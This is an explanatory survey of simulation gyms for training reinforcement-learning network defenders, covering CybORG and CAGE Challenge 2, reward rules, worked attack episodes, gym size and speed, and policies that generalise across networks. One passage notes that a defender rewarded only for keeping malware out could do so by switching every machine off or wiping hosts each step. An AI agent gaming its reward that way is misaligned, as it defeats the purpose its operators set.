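# Simulation gyms for training cyber defence agents: their scale, their attacker models and what they can test

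## What is a cyber defence gym, and how does an agent learn in one?

A cyber defence gym is a training environment for software that defends a computer network. It contains a model of a network, with laptops, servers and firewalls, and an attacker that tries to take them over. The software being trained is called an agent. At each step it picks an action, such as inspecting a machine or wiping it clean. The gym works out the consequences and returns an observation, which is what the defender could now know about the network, and a reward, which is a number that scores how well the defence is going. The agent is never told which action was right, but over thousands of rounds it comes to favour actions that lead to higher total rewards. This trial-and-error method is called reinforcement learning.

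The name comes from a software format that OpenAI released for environments of this kind. Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023) explain the format in *Autonomous Cyber Defence* with a toy problem called cart-pole, in which a cart must keep a pole balanced on its end. The agent observes four numbers and moves the cart left or right, and the gym computes where the cart and pole go next. Every gym takes in actions and returns observations and rewards in the same way, so a network specialist can build the environment and a machine learning specialist can train the agent.

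A cyber gym has up to three kinds of agent, named by colour. The blue agent is the defender and usually the one in training. The red agent is the attacker, which may follow fixed rules, learn, or run on a language model. A green agent stands in for ordinary users, whose harmless activity can set off false alarms.

Gyms also differ in whether they simulate or emulate the network. A simulator computes the effect of each action from a model, so a successful break-in only changes some stored values. An emulator carries out the action on virtual machines that run real software. *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023) notes that CyGIL, a gym from Canada's defence research agency, is an emulator. CybORG, the Australian gym that dominates this literature, was meant to have both, so that agents could train quickly in the simulator and then be tested in the emulator on Amazon's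 cloud. But the review *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023) lists the emulator as closed source, and *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* (Nyberg and Johnson, 2024) reports that the developers have confirmed that work on it has stopped. Outside researchers therefore use CybORG as a simulator.

### Policies, episodes and returns

The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action from its observations. In practice this is nearly always a neural network: the observation goes in as a row of numbers, and a probability for each available action comes out. An episode is one run of the gym from a starting state to an end point, after which the gym resets. The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of its rewards over the episode:

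J = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … + γ^(T−1)R_T

Here T is the number of steps and γ, the discount factor, is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. With γ = 1, every step counts equally. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 10 at step 15 counts as about 8.7, so later penalties matter slightly less than earlier ones. *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (Le and Stadler, 2025) uses γ = 0.99 in training but defines the defender's goal as the undiscounted sum, with γ = 1.

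The most common training algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The agent plays a batch of episodes with its current policy and records every observation, action and reward. For each action, the algorithm then estimates an advantage, which is how much better the rest of the episode went than predicted from that position. It adjusts the network to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A clipping rule removes any benefit from pushing an action's probability too far from its old value in one update, because one lucky batch could otherwise ruin a decent policy. Le and Stadler set this limit at 20 per cent. After the update, the agent plays another batch. Le and Stadler repeat this cycle 400 times, with 100 episodes of 100 steps each time, for a total of four million steps per training run.

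### What the defender cannot see

In chess both players see the whole board. A network defender does not know which machines the attacker holds, and has to work from alarms that sometimes fail to sound. The standard mathematical description of such a problem is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, however the system got there. Le and Stadler write it as a tuple of nine parts, (S, D, P, O, Z, R, γ, T, B), which on a network come to this:

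| Part | Meaning | On a network |
|---|---|---|
| S | states | for every host (machine): how far the attacker has got, which services run, which of them the attacker has scanned |
| D | actions | what the defender can do, and to which host |
| P | transition probabilities | how likely each next state is, given the present state and the defender's action |
| O | observations | one reading per host, such as "scanned", "alarm" or "attacker has root access" |
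| Z | observation function | how likely each reading is, given the true state; missed alarms enter here |
| R | reward | penalties for compromised hosts and for costly actions |
| γ, T | discount factor and horizon | how much later steps count, and how many there are |
| B | belief states | the defender's probabilities over all possible states |

The table has no separate row for the attacker because Le and Stadler assume that the attacker follows a fixed strategy, which makes its moves part of P.

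The belief state is what a perfectly rational defender would carry from step to step. The update has two parts:

new belief in s ∝ Z(observation | s, action) × Σ over s′ of P(s | s′, action) × old belief in s′

The sum moves every possible earlier state forward by one step. The factor Z then gives more weight to the states that would have produced the actual observation. With around 10³⁹ possible states, no computer can do this exactly, so Le and Stadler keep a sample of candidate states, run each through the simulator, and discard any whose simulated observation differs from the real one. Their PPO network then acts on one candidate drawn from those that remain.

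This helped more against one type of attacker than another. Over 100 steps against an attacker that explores the network as it goes, their defender averaged −11.56, compared with −16.6 for the top entry on the public leaderboard. Against an attacker that heads straight for its target, the averages were −12.82 and −13.76, a difference well within one standard deviation. However, the filter needs a working copy of the simulator, including the attacker, for every decision, and nobody has such a copy of a real intruder.

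### CAGE Challenge 2

The scores above come from CAGE Challenge 2, a scenario that runs on CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. CAGE (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation) is a series of public competitions from the Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), an international defence research partnership. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration, Automation* (2026) still calls CybORG the standard benchmark for research on autonomous cyber agents.

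A CybORG scenario defines the agents, their actions, each host's configuration, the connections between hosts, the initial state and how rewards are computed. Each action has preconditions and effects. For example, an attacker must enter a machine before it can raise its privileges there. *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025) describes the information an agent receives after an action as a dictionary. One entry records whether the action succeeded, failed or had an unknown result, and the others list each host's sessions, users, processes and network interfaces.

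*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of the second challenge. The network supports a factory and has 13 hosts in three subnets. The first subnet has five user machines, User0 to User4. The second has three enterprise servers, Ent0 to Ent2, and the machine the defender works from. The third has three operational hosts and the operational server, which the factory needs to function. The attacker starts every episode with root access (full administrative control) on User0, and the defender cannot remove it from that machine.

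From User0, the attacker follows a fixed sequence. It discovers the hosts on a subnet, discovers the services on one of them, exploits a weak service to get in, escalates its privileges to root, and moves on. On the operational server, it finishes with Impact, an action that disrupts the factory's work. The competition used two scripted attackers that follow this sequence: B-line, which is programmed with the shortest route, and Meander, which explores the network. It also used a third attacker that does nothing.

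The raw observation is a long list of processes, files and connections. CAGE 2 includes a wrapper that reduces this list to the kind of activity seen on each host and the attacker's apparent level of access there. Each of these two readings takes two bits, so the defender receives 4 × 13 = 52 bits per step for the 13 hosts.

Its actions fall into a few types. Sleep does nothing. Kiely and colleagues describe Monitor as a broad sweep of the network, while Nyberg and Johnson class it with Sleep as an action without effect. The two descriptions are consistent if "effect" means a change to the network. Analyse lists the processes and files on one host, which can reveal an intruder. Remove throws the attacker off a host if the attacker has ordinary user access there, but fails if the attacker has root access. Restore returns a host to a clean state whatever access the attacker has, but it incurs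 a penalty and deletes any decoys on the host.

Decoys are fake services that the attacker can never exploit. Laying one takes a single step, and the attacker usually needs at least two to find out that its effort was wasted. There are eight kinds, but not every host can run all of them. According to the tables in *CybORG++* (Emerson, Bates and colleagues, 2024), User1 can run four and Ent1 only one.

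At each step the defender's reward, in the version that Kiely and colleagues give, is

R = −0.1 × (hosts − 1) − servers − restore − 10 × impact

"Hosts" and "servers" count the machines on which the attacker has root access. The −1 removes the penalty for User0, which the defender cannot take back from the attacker. "Restore" is 1 if the defender used that action in this step, and "impact" is 1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server. No term is positive, so the highest possible score for an episode is zero.

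### Fifteen steps of an attack

A hand calculation illustrates these numbers. The attacker, B-line, follows the route in Le and Stadler's configuration table, where root on User1 reveals Ent1 and root on Ent2 reveals the operational server. The calculation assumes that every exploit works but yields only user access, and that the defender moves first in each step. (Le and Stadler concede that this order looks odd, but they found that the simulator works this way.) A passive defender chooses Sleep every time.

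| Steps | The attacker's progress | Reward per step | Subtotal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | discovers the user subnet, scans User1, exploits it | 0 | 0 |
| 4–6 | gains root on User1; scans and exploits Ent1 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| 7–10 | gains root on Ent1; discovers the enterprise subnet; scans and exploits Ent2 | −1.1 | −4.4 |
| 11–13 | gains root on Ent2; scans and exploits the operational server | −2.1 | −6.3 |
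| 14 | gains root on the operational server | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| 15 | disrupts the operational server | −13.1 | −13.1 |

The total is −27.2, and almost half of it comes from the last step. The attacker can then repeat Impact until the episode ends. After 30 steps, the shortest episode length in the competition, the passive defender's total is −223.7.

Now an active defender meets the same attacker. It misses the first break-in and catches the later ones.

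| Step | Defender | Attacker | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitor | discovers the user subnet | 0 |
| 2 | Monitor | scans User1 | 0 |
| 3 | Monitor | exploits User1; no alarm | 0 |
| 4 | Monitor | gains root on User1, learns of Ent1 | −0.1 |
| 5 | Analyse User1, finds the intruder | scans Ent1 | −0.1 |
| 6 | Restore User1 | exploits Ent1; alarm | −1 |
| 7 | Remove on Ent1 | tries to escalate, fails | 0 |
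| 8 | Monitor | exploits Ent1 again; alarm | 0 |
| 9 | Remove on Ent1 | tries to escalate, fails | 0 |
| 10–15 | Monitor and Remove in turn | same two moves | 0 |

The total is −1.2. The attacker never gets root on a server because the defender moves first in each step, and its Remove action ends the attacker's access to Ent1 before the attacker tries to escalate its privileges.

Whether Restore was the best move at step 6 depends on how long the episode will run. If the defender had left the intruder on User1, it would have lost 0.1 a step from step 4 onwards. By step 15 that adds up to 1.2, the same as the defender that restored has lost. By step 30 it adds up to 2.7, while the defender that restored has still lost only 1.2. Something similar happened in the competition, where Kiely and colleagues found that their first-listed agent laid more decoys in short episodes and relied more on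 finding and removing the attacker in long ones.

That agent averaged between −3.57 and −3.36 against B-line over 30 steps, so the episode in the table was an easy one for the defender. Its alarms never failed from step 6 on, and every exploit gave the attacker the weaker kind of access. Exploiting some services gives the attacker superuser rights at once. Remove doesn't work in those cases, so the defender must use Restore, which carries a penalty.

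Published versions of the scoring rule differ. Le and Stadler penalise the defender for any access the attacker has gained, including user access. They set the penalty for each operational host at 1, whereas the formula of Kiely and colleagues, read literally, makes it 0.1. Under Le and Stadler's rule, the active defender's penalty over fifteen steps is 6.3, mostly because the attacker repeatedly gains brief access to Ent1. A defender trained on that rule would have good reason to lay decoys that stop the exploit from working at all. Emerson and colleagues also found that, in the original simulator, only certain kinds of exploit reliably triggered the penalty.

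### Why the counts differ

Papers on CAGE 2 disagree about how big it is. Kiely and colleagues count 145 defensive actions. Nyberg and Johnson break this number down into two commands without a target, plus eleven commands (Analyse, Remove, Restore and eight decoys) for each of 13 hosts. They add that the documentation lists only seven decoys, but the code has eight.

Lohn and colleagues, however, give 62 observations and 158 actions. The 62 almost certainly describes the winning entry, not the gym. Their footnote gives the winner's main network 62 inputs, 64 hidden nodes, 36 outputs and 6,372 parameters, a total that requires 62 inputs. The winning team, from Cardiff University, therefore seems to have added ten values to the standard 52. These may record past scans, which have no separate place in the 52 bits, but that is a guess. The 36 outputs are the actions that the winner considered.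 According to *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023), it picked its decoys by a greedy rule, which would explain at least part of the cut from 145. The 158 equals 2 + 13 × 12, as if there were a twelfth command with a target, but it is unclear which command that might be.

Some papers give different figures because they use another version of the scenario or count its hosts differently. Emerson and colleagues rewrote the scenario as a faster simulator, MiniCAGE, which adds readings for scans and decoys and merges the eight decoy commands into one. *SoK* (2026), a critical survey of reinforcement learning in cybersecurity, uses an environment with 78 values and 53 actions. Those totals fit MiniCAGE, where 52 values plus 13 for scans and 13 for decoys make 78, and Sleep plus four commands on each of 13 hosts makes 53. Le and Stadler count only 11 hosts because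 they leave out User0 and the defender's own machine.

Two CAGE 2 scores are comparable only if they come from the same version of the code. In August 2022, a month after the competition closed, the organisers fixed two bugs. One had made an exploit fail on User3 and User4, and the other had made every host appear to the defender as already scanned by the attacker at the start of an episode. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* used the winning agent as a baseline after retraining it on the repaired version.

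### From the first gyms to the 2023 report

Researchers were late to apply reinforcement learning to cybersecurity. In 2016 the American defence agency DARPA held its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which computers attacked and defended one another without human help. Lohn and colleagues write that the challenge involved almost no machine learning, and that as late as 2020 one of the most advanced tools available online was a network attack simulator from a 2019 undergraduate thesis. The gyms CybORG, Microsoft's CyberBattleSim, and FARLAND, from MITRE and the US National Security Agency, all date from 2021.

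The first competition followed immediately, running from August 2021 to February 2022, and the second ran from April to July 2022, according to TTCP's *CAGE Challenge* page. The third, about a network of drones, ran from September 2022 to February 2023. The fourth returned to office-style networks, with several defenders at once.

In June 2023, a joint report by the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University found no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use. For the report, Lohn and colleagues interviewed 23 experts and ran some of the competition's code. They considered the gyms small. CAGE 2 offers fewer than half as many actions as the 361 moves available on an empty Go board, while the agent that beat experts at the video game DOTA2 could choose among about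 80,000.

Their first recommendation was to invest in bigger and more realistic gyms, with more observations, actions, scenarios and kinds of attacker behaviour, though they were unsure how far scale alone would advance the field. The same recommendation includes tests that detect unknown or undesirable actions and tests for deception in the observations, which size alone does not provide.

An agent whose only goal is to keep malware off every machine could achieve it by switching every machine off. CAGE 2 guards against a mild form of this by penalising the Restore action. Without that penalty, a defender could wipe a machine at every step without losing any reward. The scenario has no comparable provision against deception. Its attackers scan, break in, escalate privileges and cause disruption, but they don't plant false evidence for the defender to find.

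## How large and fast are the gyms, and what stops them growing?

Since Lohn and colleagues called for bigger gyms in 2023, they have become far faster but only a little larger. The newest simulators can run thousands of copies of a network at once on a single machine. However, the networks in published experiments still have tens of hosts, while a large company has thousands.

The table lists the main gyms. Lohn and colleagues are the source for the makers' names and most of the entries on open code. The defender's actions in Yawning Titan and CyberBattleSim are taken from *The Road Towards Autonomous Cybersecurity Agents* (Drašar, Ruman and colleagues), which compares four simulators in detail. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) describes PrimAITE. The developers of the three newest gyms describe their own work in *NASimJax* (Simon,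 Carrasquel and colleagues, 2026), *NetForge RL* (Jankowski, 2026) and, for Cyberwheel, *Towards a High Fidelity Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents* (Oesch, Chaulagain and colleagues). A dash means that none of these works gives the figure.

| Gym | Year and maker | Hosts | Observation | Actions | Type | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASim | 2019, Jonathon Schwartz | up to 16 in its offshoots | – | attacker's scans and exploits | simulator | open |
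| CybORG (CAGE 2) | 2021, Defence Science and Technology Group, Australia | 13 | 52 bits | 145 | simulator; work on the emulator has stopped | open |
| FARLAND | 2021, MITRE and the US National Security Agency | configurable | – | – | both | closed |
| CyberBattleSim | 2021, Microsoft | configurable | – | 3 kinds for the defender | simulator | open |
| CyGIL | 2021, Defence Research and Development Canada | – | flags for files and passwords found | attacks from MITRE's CALDERA tool | emulator | closed |
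| Yawning Titan | 2022, Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), UK | configurable | – | 7 kinds for the defender | simulator | open |
| PrimAITE | Dstl, UK | configurable | – | – | simulator | – |
| Cyberwheel | 2024, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, US | configurable | alerts from modelled detectors | 5 kinds for the defender | both | open |
| NASimJax | 2026, Royal Military Academy, Belgium | 16, 26 or 40 in tests | result of the last action | 256, 416 or 640 for the attacker | simulator | open |
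| NetForge RL | 2026, Igor Jankowski | 15–30, in 100 slots | 10,617 numbers | 16 kinds for the defender | simulator | open |

NASim, NASimJax, CyGIL and CyberBattleSim serve mainly to train attackers. The paper that introduced CyGIL is from 2021, although Lohn and colleagues date the gym to 2022.

Gyms differ in how much detail they model for each host, which a host count doesn't show. In Yawning Titan, a host is little more than a vulnerability score and a flag for whether the attacker controls it. CybORG gives each host an operating system, processes, files and user accounts.

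The size of an observation can also be misleading. A NetForge RL defender receives 10,617 numbers, of which 10,000 form a 100 × 100 grid that records which hosts can reach each other. At most 30 of the 100 slots hold a real host, so at most 900 entries in the grid carry information. The rest are padding that keeps the input at a fixed size, which some newer neural network designs don't require.

### How the number of actions grows

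In an example from Lohn and colleagues, ten computers, each with ten programs that each have ten security settings, offer 1,000 possible actions if every action changes one setting. An eleventh computer would add 100 actions, so the number of actions grows in proportion to the number of computers, not exponentially as they go on to say. The number of possible combinations of settings does grow exponentially. If each setting is an on/off switch, the ten computers have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible configurations, a number with 302 digits, and the eleventh computer multiplies it by 2¹⁰⁰.

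CAGE 2 scales in the same way. A fourteenth host would add 11 actions to the existing 145 and four bits to the observation, which would multiply the number of possible observations by 16.

Extra detail inside each host can add actions faster than extra hosts do. In NASimJax, a simulator for training attackers, the count is

actions = hosts × (scans + operating systems × (services + processes))

where the last two terms count the kinds of vulnerable software. Simon and colleagues use four scans, two operating systems, three services and three processes, which makes 16 actions per host and 640 for a network of 40 hosts. With ten operating systems and thirty kinds each of service and process, the same 40 hosts would offer 24,160.

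Reinforcement learning has worked on much larger problems than CAGE 2. The DOTA2 agent had about 80,000 actions, roughly 550 times as many as in CAGE 2, and about 16,000 observations, roughly 300 times as many. Lohn and colleagues conclude that cyber agents have plenty of room to grow. But the DOTA2 agent had 159 million parameters, compared with 20,938 across all the CAGE 2 winner's neural networks, and training the DOTA2 agent meant running simulations for ten months. A video game can stay the same for that long, but Lohn and colleagues point out that a company's network and the attacks on it may change.

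Episode length also matters, because the agent has to find a good sequence of actions. CAGE 2 has 145 choices at each of 30 steps, which makes about 10⁶⁵ possible sequences.

Designers can keep the choice of actions manageable in several ways. Simon and colleagues block actions that cannot work, such as an attack on a host that the agent has not yet discovered. Jankowski has the agent choose one of 32 action types and one of 100 targets separately. The neural network then needs 132 outputs instead of 3,200, but the gym can no longer rule out a particular pairing of action and target in advance. Lohn and colleagues suggest dividing the work among several agents. One might treat computers as black boxes and decide which to isolate or clean, while another watches the processes on each machine and reports whether it is infected.

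### Which actions are missing

Real defenders can do many things that the gyms leave out. In 2023 Lohn and colleagues compared four gyms (CybORG, CyberBattleSim, Yawning Titan and one from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory) with two standard catalogues. ATT&CK is MITRE's classification of what attackers do, and OpenC2 is a vocabulary of defensive commands such as "deny", "contain", "update" and "restore". Together the gyms covered only a small fraction of the entries, even when partial coverage by one gym was enough to count. That fraction overstates the coverage, because each entry stands for many different operations.

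CAGE 2 has a Restore action but nothing that corresponds to "contain" or "update". *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (Tholl, Rivest and colleagues, 2025) fills these gaps with three new actions, including Isolate, which unplugs a host from the network, and UnIsolate, which reconnects it. An intruder on an isolated host can do nothing, but it keeps its access, so the defender must still use Remove or Restore. The penalty for the disruption caused by isolation is 0.2 for a user machine, 0.4 for an enterprise server and 0.5 for an operational host.

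The third action, Patch, makes break-ins less likely. Each host has a patch score, which starts at 0 and gives the probability that an exploit or an attempt to gain root access fails. Patch raises the score by 0.3, and each attempt by the attacker lowers it by 0.35. After three patches, the score is 0.9, and the attacker's next three attempts fail with probabilities of 0.9, 0.55 and 0.2. Without further patching, the attacker therefore has about a 90 per cent chance of succeeding within three attempts. Real patches don't wear off under attack, but Tholl and colleagues chose this rule to represent the attacker's reconnaissance and to stop the defender from relying on Patch alone.

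The new version offers fewer actions than the old one. Tholl and colleagues removed the decoys because they think defenders should set up such traps beforehand. They also removed Monitor because the gym runs it automatically after every step. That leaves six commands, or 78 actions if each can target any of the 13 hosts.

In Tholl and colleagues' test, PPO learned about as well in the new version as in the original, so the additions don't prevent learning, but the test does not show that they produce a better defender. Tholl and colleagues also changed the observations and the scale of the rewards, which makes the effect of the new actions hard to isolate. The training runs in their search for good settings lasted only 4,800 steps (150 episodes of 32 steps), compared with four million in Le and Stadler's training. The best PPO agent in that search averaged −48.5 over its last ten episodes,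 while the leading competition agent averaged about −3.5 against B-line in episodes of almost the same length. The two agents may not have had the same actions or faced the same attackers, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that Tholl and colleagues' agents were still weak.

A more detailed simulator does not always give the defender more choices. Even Yawning Titan, the most abstract of the four simulators that Drašar and colleagues compared, let its defender isolate a host, reconnect it and reduce its vulnerability.

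### What a step of experience costs

Training an agent takes millions of steps, so the time per step limits how complex a gym can be. Lohn and colleagues measured this time in 2023, using code adapted from CybORG and the winning CAGE 2 agents. The simulation ran on an ordinary processor and the neural network on a graphics chip (GPU). Each update of the neural network took 232 milliseconds but happened only once every 20,000 steps.

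| Task | Time per step | Time for ten million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating the network | 3.15 ms | 8.75 hours |
| Choosing an action | 0.97 ms | 2.7 hours |
| Updating the neural network | 0.012 ms on average | 2 minutes |

The GPU cost 3.3 times as much as the processor, so the first two tasks cost about the same. Together they cost about 150 times as much as the updates. Researchers also have to train many agents to find settings that work. Tholl and colleagues tried 162 combinations of settings for PPO alone. Running each combination once for ten million steps would take one machine 77 days in total at the speeds in the table.

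The remedy is to simulate many networks at once. A program can store the states of thousands of networks as one large block of numbers and apply the same update to all of them. MiniCAGE, the rewritten version of CAGE 2, does this. Emerson and colleagues timed it against the original at four numbers of iterations, and it ran about 15, 65, 950 and 800 times as fast. The 950-fold speedup was measured with 100 parallel iterations on one processor. At that speedup, ten million steps at the 3.15 milliseconds above would take 33 seconds instead of 8.75 hours.

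MiniCAGE is faster partly because it drops CybORG's bulky files and complex processes. Emerson and colleagues attribute much of CybORG's slowness to a design meant to accommodate a future emulator. Outside researchers never got that emulator, but the design still slowed their training.

To check that MiniCAGE behaves like the original, Emerson and colleagues paired each of three simple defenders with each of the two scripted attackers and ran every pair for 500 episodes of 100 steps. The total rewards in the two versions matched almost perfectly, with a correlation of 1.00. This is good evidence for those six pairs, but weaker evidence for a defender in training, which tries unusual sequences of actions and may reach situations where the two programs differ.

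Emerson and colleagues also released a corrected version of the original. In the old code, a decoy of the file-transfer service Vsftpd appeared as a decoy of the web server Apache, and the defender could not remove a decoy called Femitter. Some hosts resisted exploits that should have worked. The defender's observations omitted many of the break-ins on certain hosts. Emerson and colleagues think these faults probably influenced the strategies defenders learned.

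Code that is hard to change also keeps gyms from growing. According to Hicks and colleagues, the Cyberwheel team tried to extend CAGE 2 before building a new gym instead. The team's reasons included a network layout that users could not reconfigure, an observation format that scaled badly and code that no longer did anything.

### How fast the newest simulators really are

Jankowski reports that a reduced core of NetForge RL runs 250,000 steps a second on a laptop processor while simulating 4,096 networks at once. At that speed, ten million steps take 40 seconds. In the full gym, defenders work from imitation Windows event logs, which the program writes as text and then converts to numbers. The core skips these steps and gives the defender a single alert value for each host. Because the observations differ, a defender trained on the core can't be moved to the full gym.

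The full version runs at about 144 steps a second, so ten million steps would take 19 hours. CybORG ran faster in 2023, although on a different machine.

Even on the core, training is much slower than simulation alone. Jankowski's demonstration run completed 246,000 steps in about a minute, or roughly 4,100 a second, so ten million steps would take about 40 minutes. Once the simulation is fast, most of the time is probably spent starting the program, choosing actions and updating the neural network.

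NASimJax is faster still, reaching four million steps a second with training included, about 80 times the speed of NASim. But it has no defender and does not model whether the attack is detected.

At these speeds, computing time is no longer the main obstacle. A graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory can hold 4,096 copies of a 200-host NASimJax network, yet the largest networks that Simon and colleagues used for training had 40 hosts, and even those were too hard for their standard agents. After a billion steps, PPO gained the required access to every sensitive host in about 15 per cent of the test networks. PQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action, did so in about 37 per cent. Simon and colleagues do not consider either a meaningful policy. The 40-host networks had only 2.5 times as many actions as the 16-host networks, and the agents were given ten times as much training.

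### Timed actions and tests of single skills

A gym can also be made more realistic by giving actions different durations. In CAGE 2, every action takes one step. In NetForge RL, scanning a host for services takes three ticks, an exploit takes five or six, and isolating a host takes one. If the attacker starts a five-tick exploit at tick 0 and the defender orders isolation at tick 2, the isolation takes effect at tick 3 and cancels the exploit.

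The defender can't see the exploit in progress, because an action appears in the logs only when it finishes. It has to respond to the scan that came before if it is to act in time. Each agent can have only one action under way, so a defender that starts a four-tick reset of the network's login credentials can do nothing else until the reset ends.

Hicks and colleagues recommend this kind of timing because real defensive actions take anywhere from seconds to many minutes and overlap with the attacker's. But they regard converting continuous network activity into separate steps as an open problem.

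NetForge RL also comes with six short tests, which Jankowski calls diagnostic probes. Each one measures a single skill on a scale from 0 to 1:

- **Memory:** dealing with an intruder who is already present at the start.
- **Attention:** finding one real alert among false ones of equal severity.
- **Temporal reasoning:** containing an attack when the logs arrive late.
- **Precision:** leaving clean hosts connected.
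- **Safety:** protecting industrial equipment from physical destruction.
- **Generalisation:** containing an attack while the network itself is changing.

A simple rule-based defender handled the memory, safety and generalisation tests but scored 0.50 on attention, because the false alerts led it to isolate clean hosts. It scored 0.79 on temporal reasoning. A defender that acted at random scored near zero on most tests but did well on precision, where doing nothing is safe, so a high score on one test can be misleading. Jankowski has run the tests mainly on scripted defenders and has not checked the gym's behaviour against a real network.

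### Does a bigger gym train a better defender?

Lohn and colleagues expected more realistic gyms to produce more capable defenders. *SoK* similarly recommends training in the most realistic environment feasible, because a policy learned in a simple one may fail elsewhere. It judges that 12 of 66 published studies used contrived or overly simple environments. The risk of such failure is a good reason to distrust simple gyms, but it does not measure how much adding any particular feature helps.

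Hicks and colleagues, drawing on a November 2025 workshop of 25 specialists, are more cautious about complexity. They recommend starting with a "minimum viable problem", a small version of the task that keeps its essential decisions and causes, and adding realism once that version is well understood. They warn against complexity that adds nothing to the learning signal, the information an agent uses to learn which actions lead to better results. For example, if a simulator tracked thousands of files that have no bearing on any attack, each step would take longer, and if the files appeared in the observation, the agent would have to learn to ignore them. They are especially wary of custom simulators with a medium level of detail, which can be complicated and still get the real network wrong.

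However, they do not recommend staying small, because they think whatever the gym leaves out limits how well the defender can perform on a real network, however good the training. The two concerns are compatible if a detail is worth including only when it changes what the defender should do. By that test, action times are worth including because they determine whether isolating a host will stop an exploit, but the empty slots in NetForge RL's grid are not.

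All this is expert judgement. The closest to an experiment is a study by Simon and colleagues, who varied how densely the parts of a network connect to one another. In a sparse network the attacker can reach fewer hosts, so the task is usually shorter. On networks of 26 and 40 hosts, agents trained on the sparsest networks did best at every density, including densities higher than any they had trained on. Simon and colleagues say this is because these agents met easy tasks early and built up skill before facing long attack paths.

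Training on dense networks could also work if the program chose the networks well. With 26 hosts and the densest training networks, agents that trained on a new random network in each episode solved only about 29 per cent of the test networks, or 19 per cent with a memory component added. Agents with the memory component solved more than 90 per cent when the training method returned them to the networks where they had most left to learn. The difficulty and order of the training networks therefore mattered a lot, even with the same number of hosts. However, these agents were attackers, and Simon and colleagues tested them only in the simulator used for training.

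There is less evidence about defenders. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) covers several network sizes in Yawning Titan and CAGE, but making these networks larger does not make them more realistic. The paper acknowledges that both gyms leave out much of the complexity of real networks, including attackers that adapt and don't take turns with the defender.

A direct test would train the same kind of defender in a simple gym and in a detailed one, with equal computing time, and compare the two defenders on a third, more realistic network. None of these studies does this. Equal computing time matters because simple gyms provide much more practice in the same period. The reduced core of NetForge RL can simulate about 1,700 steps in the time one copy of the full version takes to simulate one. Jankowski has not tested which of the two would produce the better defender.

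## Can one defender handle networks of different sizes and shapes?

Computers join and leave a real network every day. The most common kind of defender works only on the exact network in its training gym, so it would need retraining after each change. Researchers have tried to fix this by changing how the neural network processes information about the hosts. They have also split the work among several smaller policies, which makes the task easier but does not by itself let a defender handle extra hosts.

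### Why a plain neural network fails

In CAGE 2, a plain neural network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) has 52 inputs, four for each of the 13 hosts. Each input has its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Adding a fourteenth host raises the number of inputs to 56, but the trained network has no weights for the last four and no outputs for the new host's eleven actions. Padding the input with spare slots doesn't help if a slot stays empty throughout training, because its weights then remain untrained.

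Reordering the hosts causes problems even when their number stays the same, because an MLP can tell hosts apart only by their position in the row. If a laptop and a server swap places in the row while the real network stays the same, an alarm on the laptop reaches the weights trained on the server's data, and the action that used to restore the server now wipes the laptop.

King, Bowman and Huang (2025), in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested how shuffling every host's position affected their defenders' scores on CAGE 2. One defender, which read the hosts in a fixed order in its final layers, originally scored a total of −57.30 over two attackers and three episode lengths, close to the competition winner's −54.57. After the shuffle, it scored −1,950.72, close to the roughly −1,999 of a defender that acts at random. The scores of two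 other versions, which apply the same weights to every host, changed by less than 2 per cent.

### Reading the hosts as a set

An entity-based policy treats the network as a collection of objects of known types, in no particular order. Symes Thompson, Mavroudis and colleagues (2024), in *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, built one for Yawning Titan, where the defender sees only a vulnerability score and a compromise flag for each host. The policy works in four steps:

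1. A small neural network turns each host's two numbers into a longer list of numbers, an embedding. Every host goes through the same weights.
2. Two attention layers let the hosts exchange information. Each embedding takes in a weighted mix of the others, with more weight on those that match it best.
3. One output chooses the type of action, either restoring a host or making it less vulnerable.
4. Another output gives each host a score s and turns the scores into probabilities:

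P(host i) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

If three hosts score 2, 0 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.79. Adding a fourth host with a score of 0 adds one term to the sum and lowers the first host's probability to 0.71. This requires no new weights, and reordering the hosts only reorders their probabilities.

Symes Thompson and colleagues trained this policy and a plain PPO agent for ten million steps each, on networks of 10, 20 or 40 hosts. The plain agent did almost as well as the entity-based one when the network stayed the same in every episode, but it struggled to learn at all when each episode used a new random network. The researchers then tested entity-based policies on 1,000 random networks of each size. A score of 100 means that the attacker never held any host.

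| Training networks | Score on 10 hosts | Score on 20 hosts | Score on 40 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hosts | 93.8 | 96.3 | 97.6 |
| 20 hosts | 93.8 | 96.2 | 95.5 |
| 40 hosts | 92.8 | 96.3 | 97.6 |

The plain agent has no entry because it can't run on a network of another size. Symes Thompson and colleagues call most of the differences negligible and the 95.5 slightly lower, but percentages make a defender look better than it is on a large network. On 40 hosts, a score of 97.6 means that the attacker held an average of 0.96 hosts, and 95.5 means 1.8, nearly twice as many.

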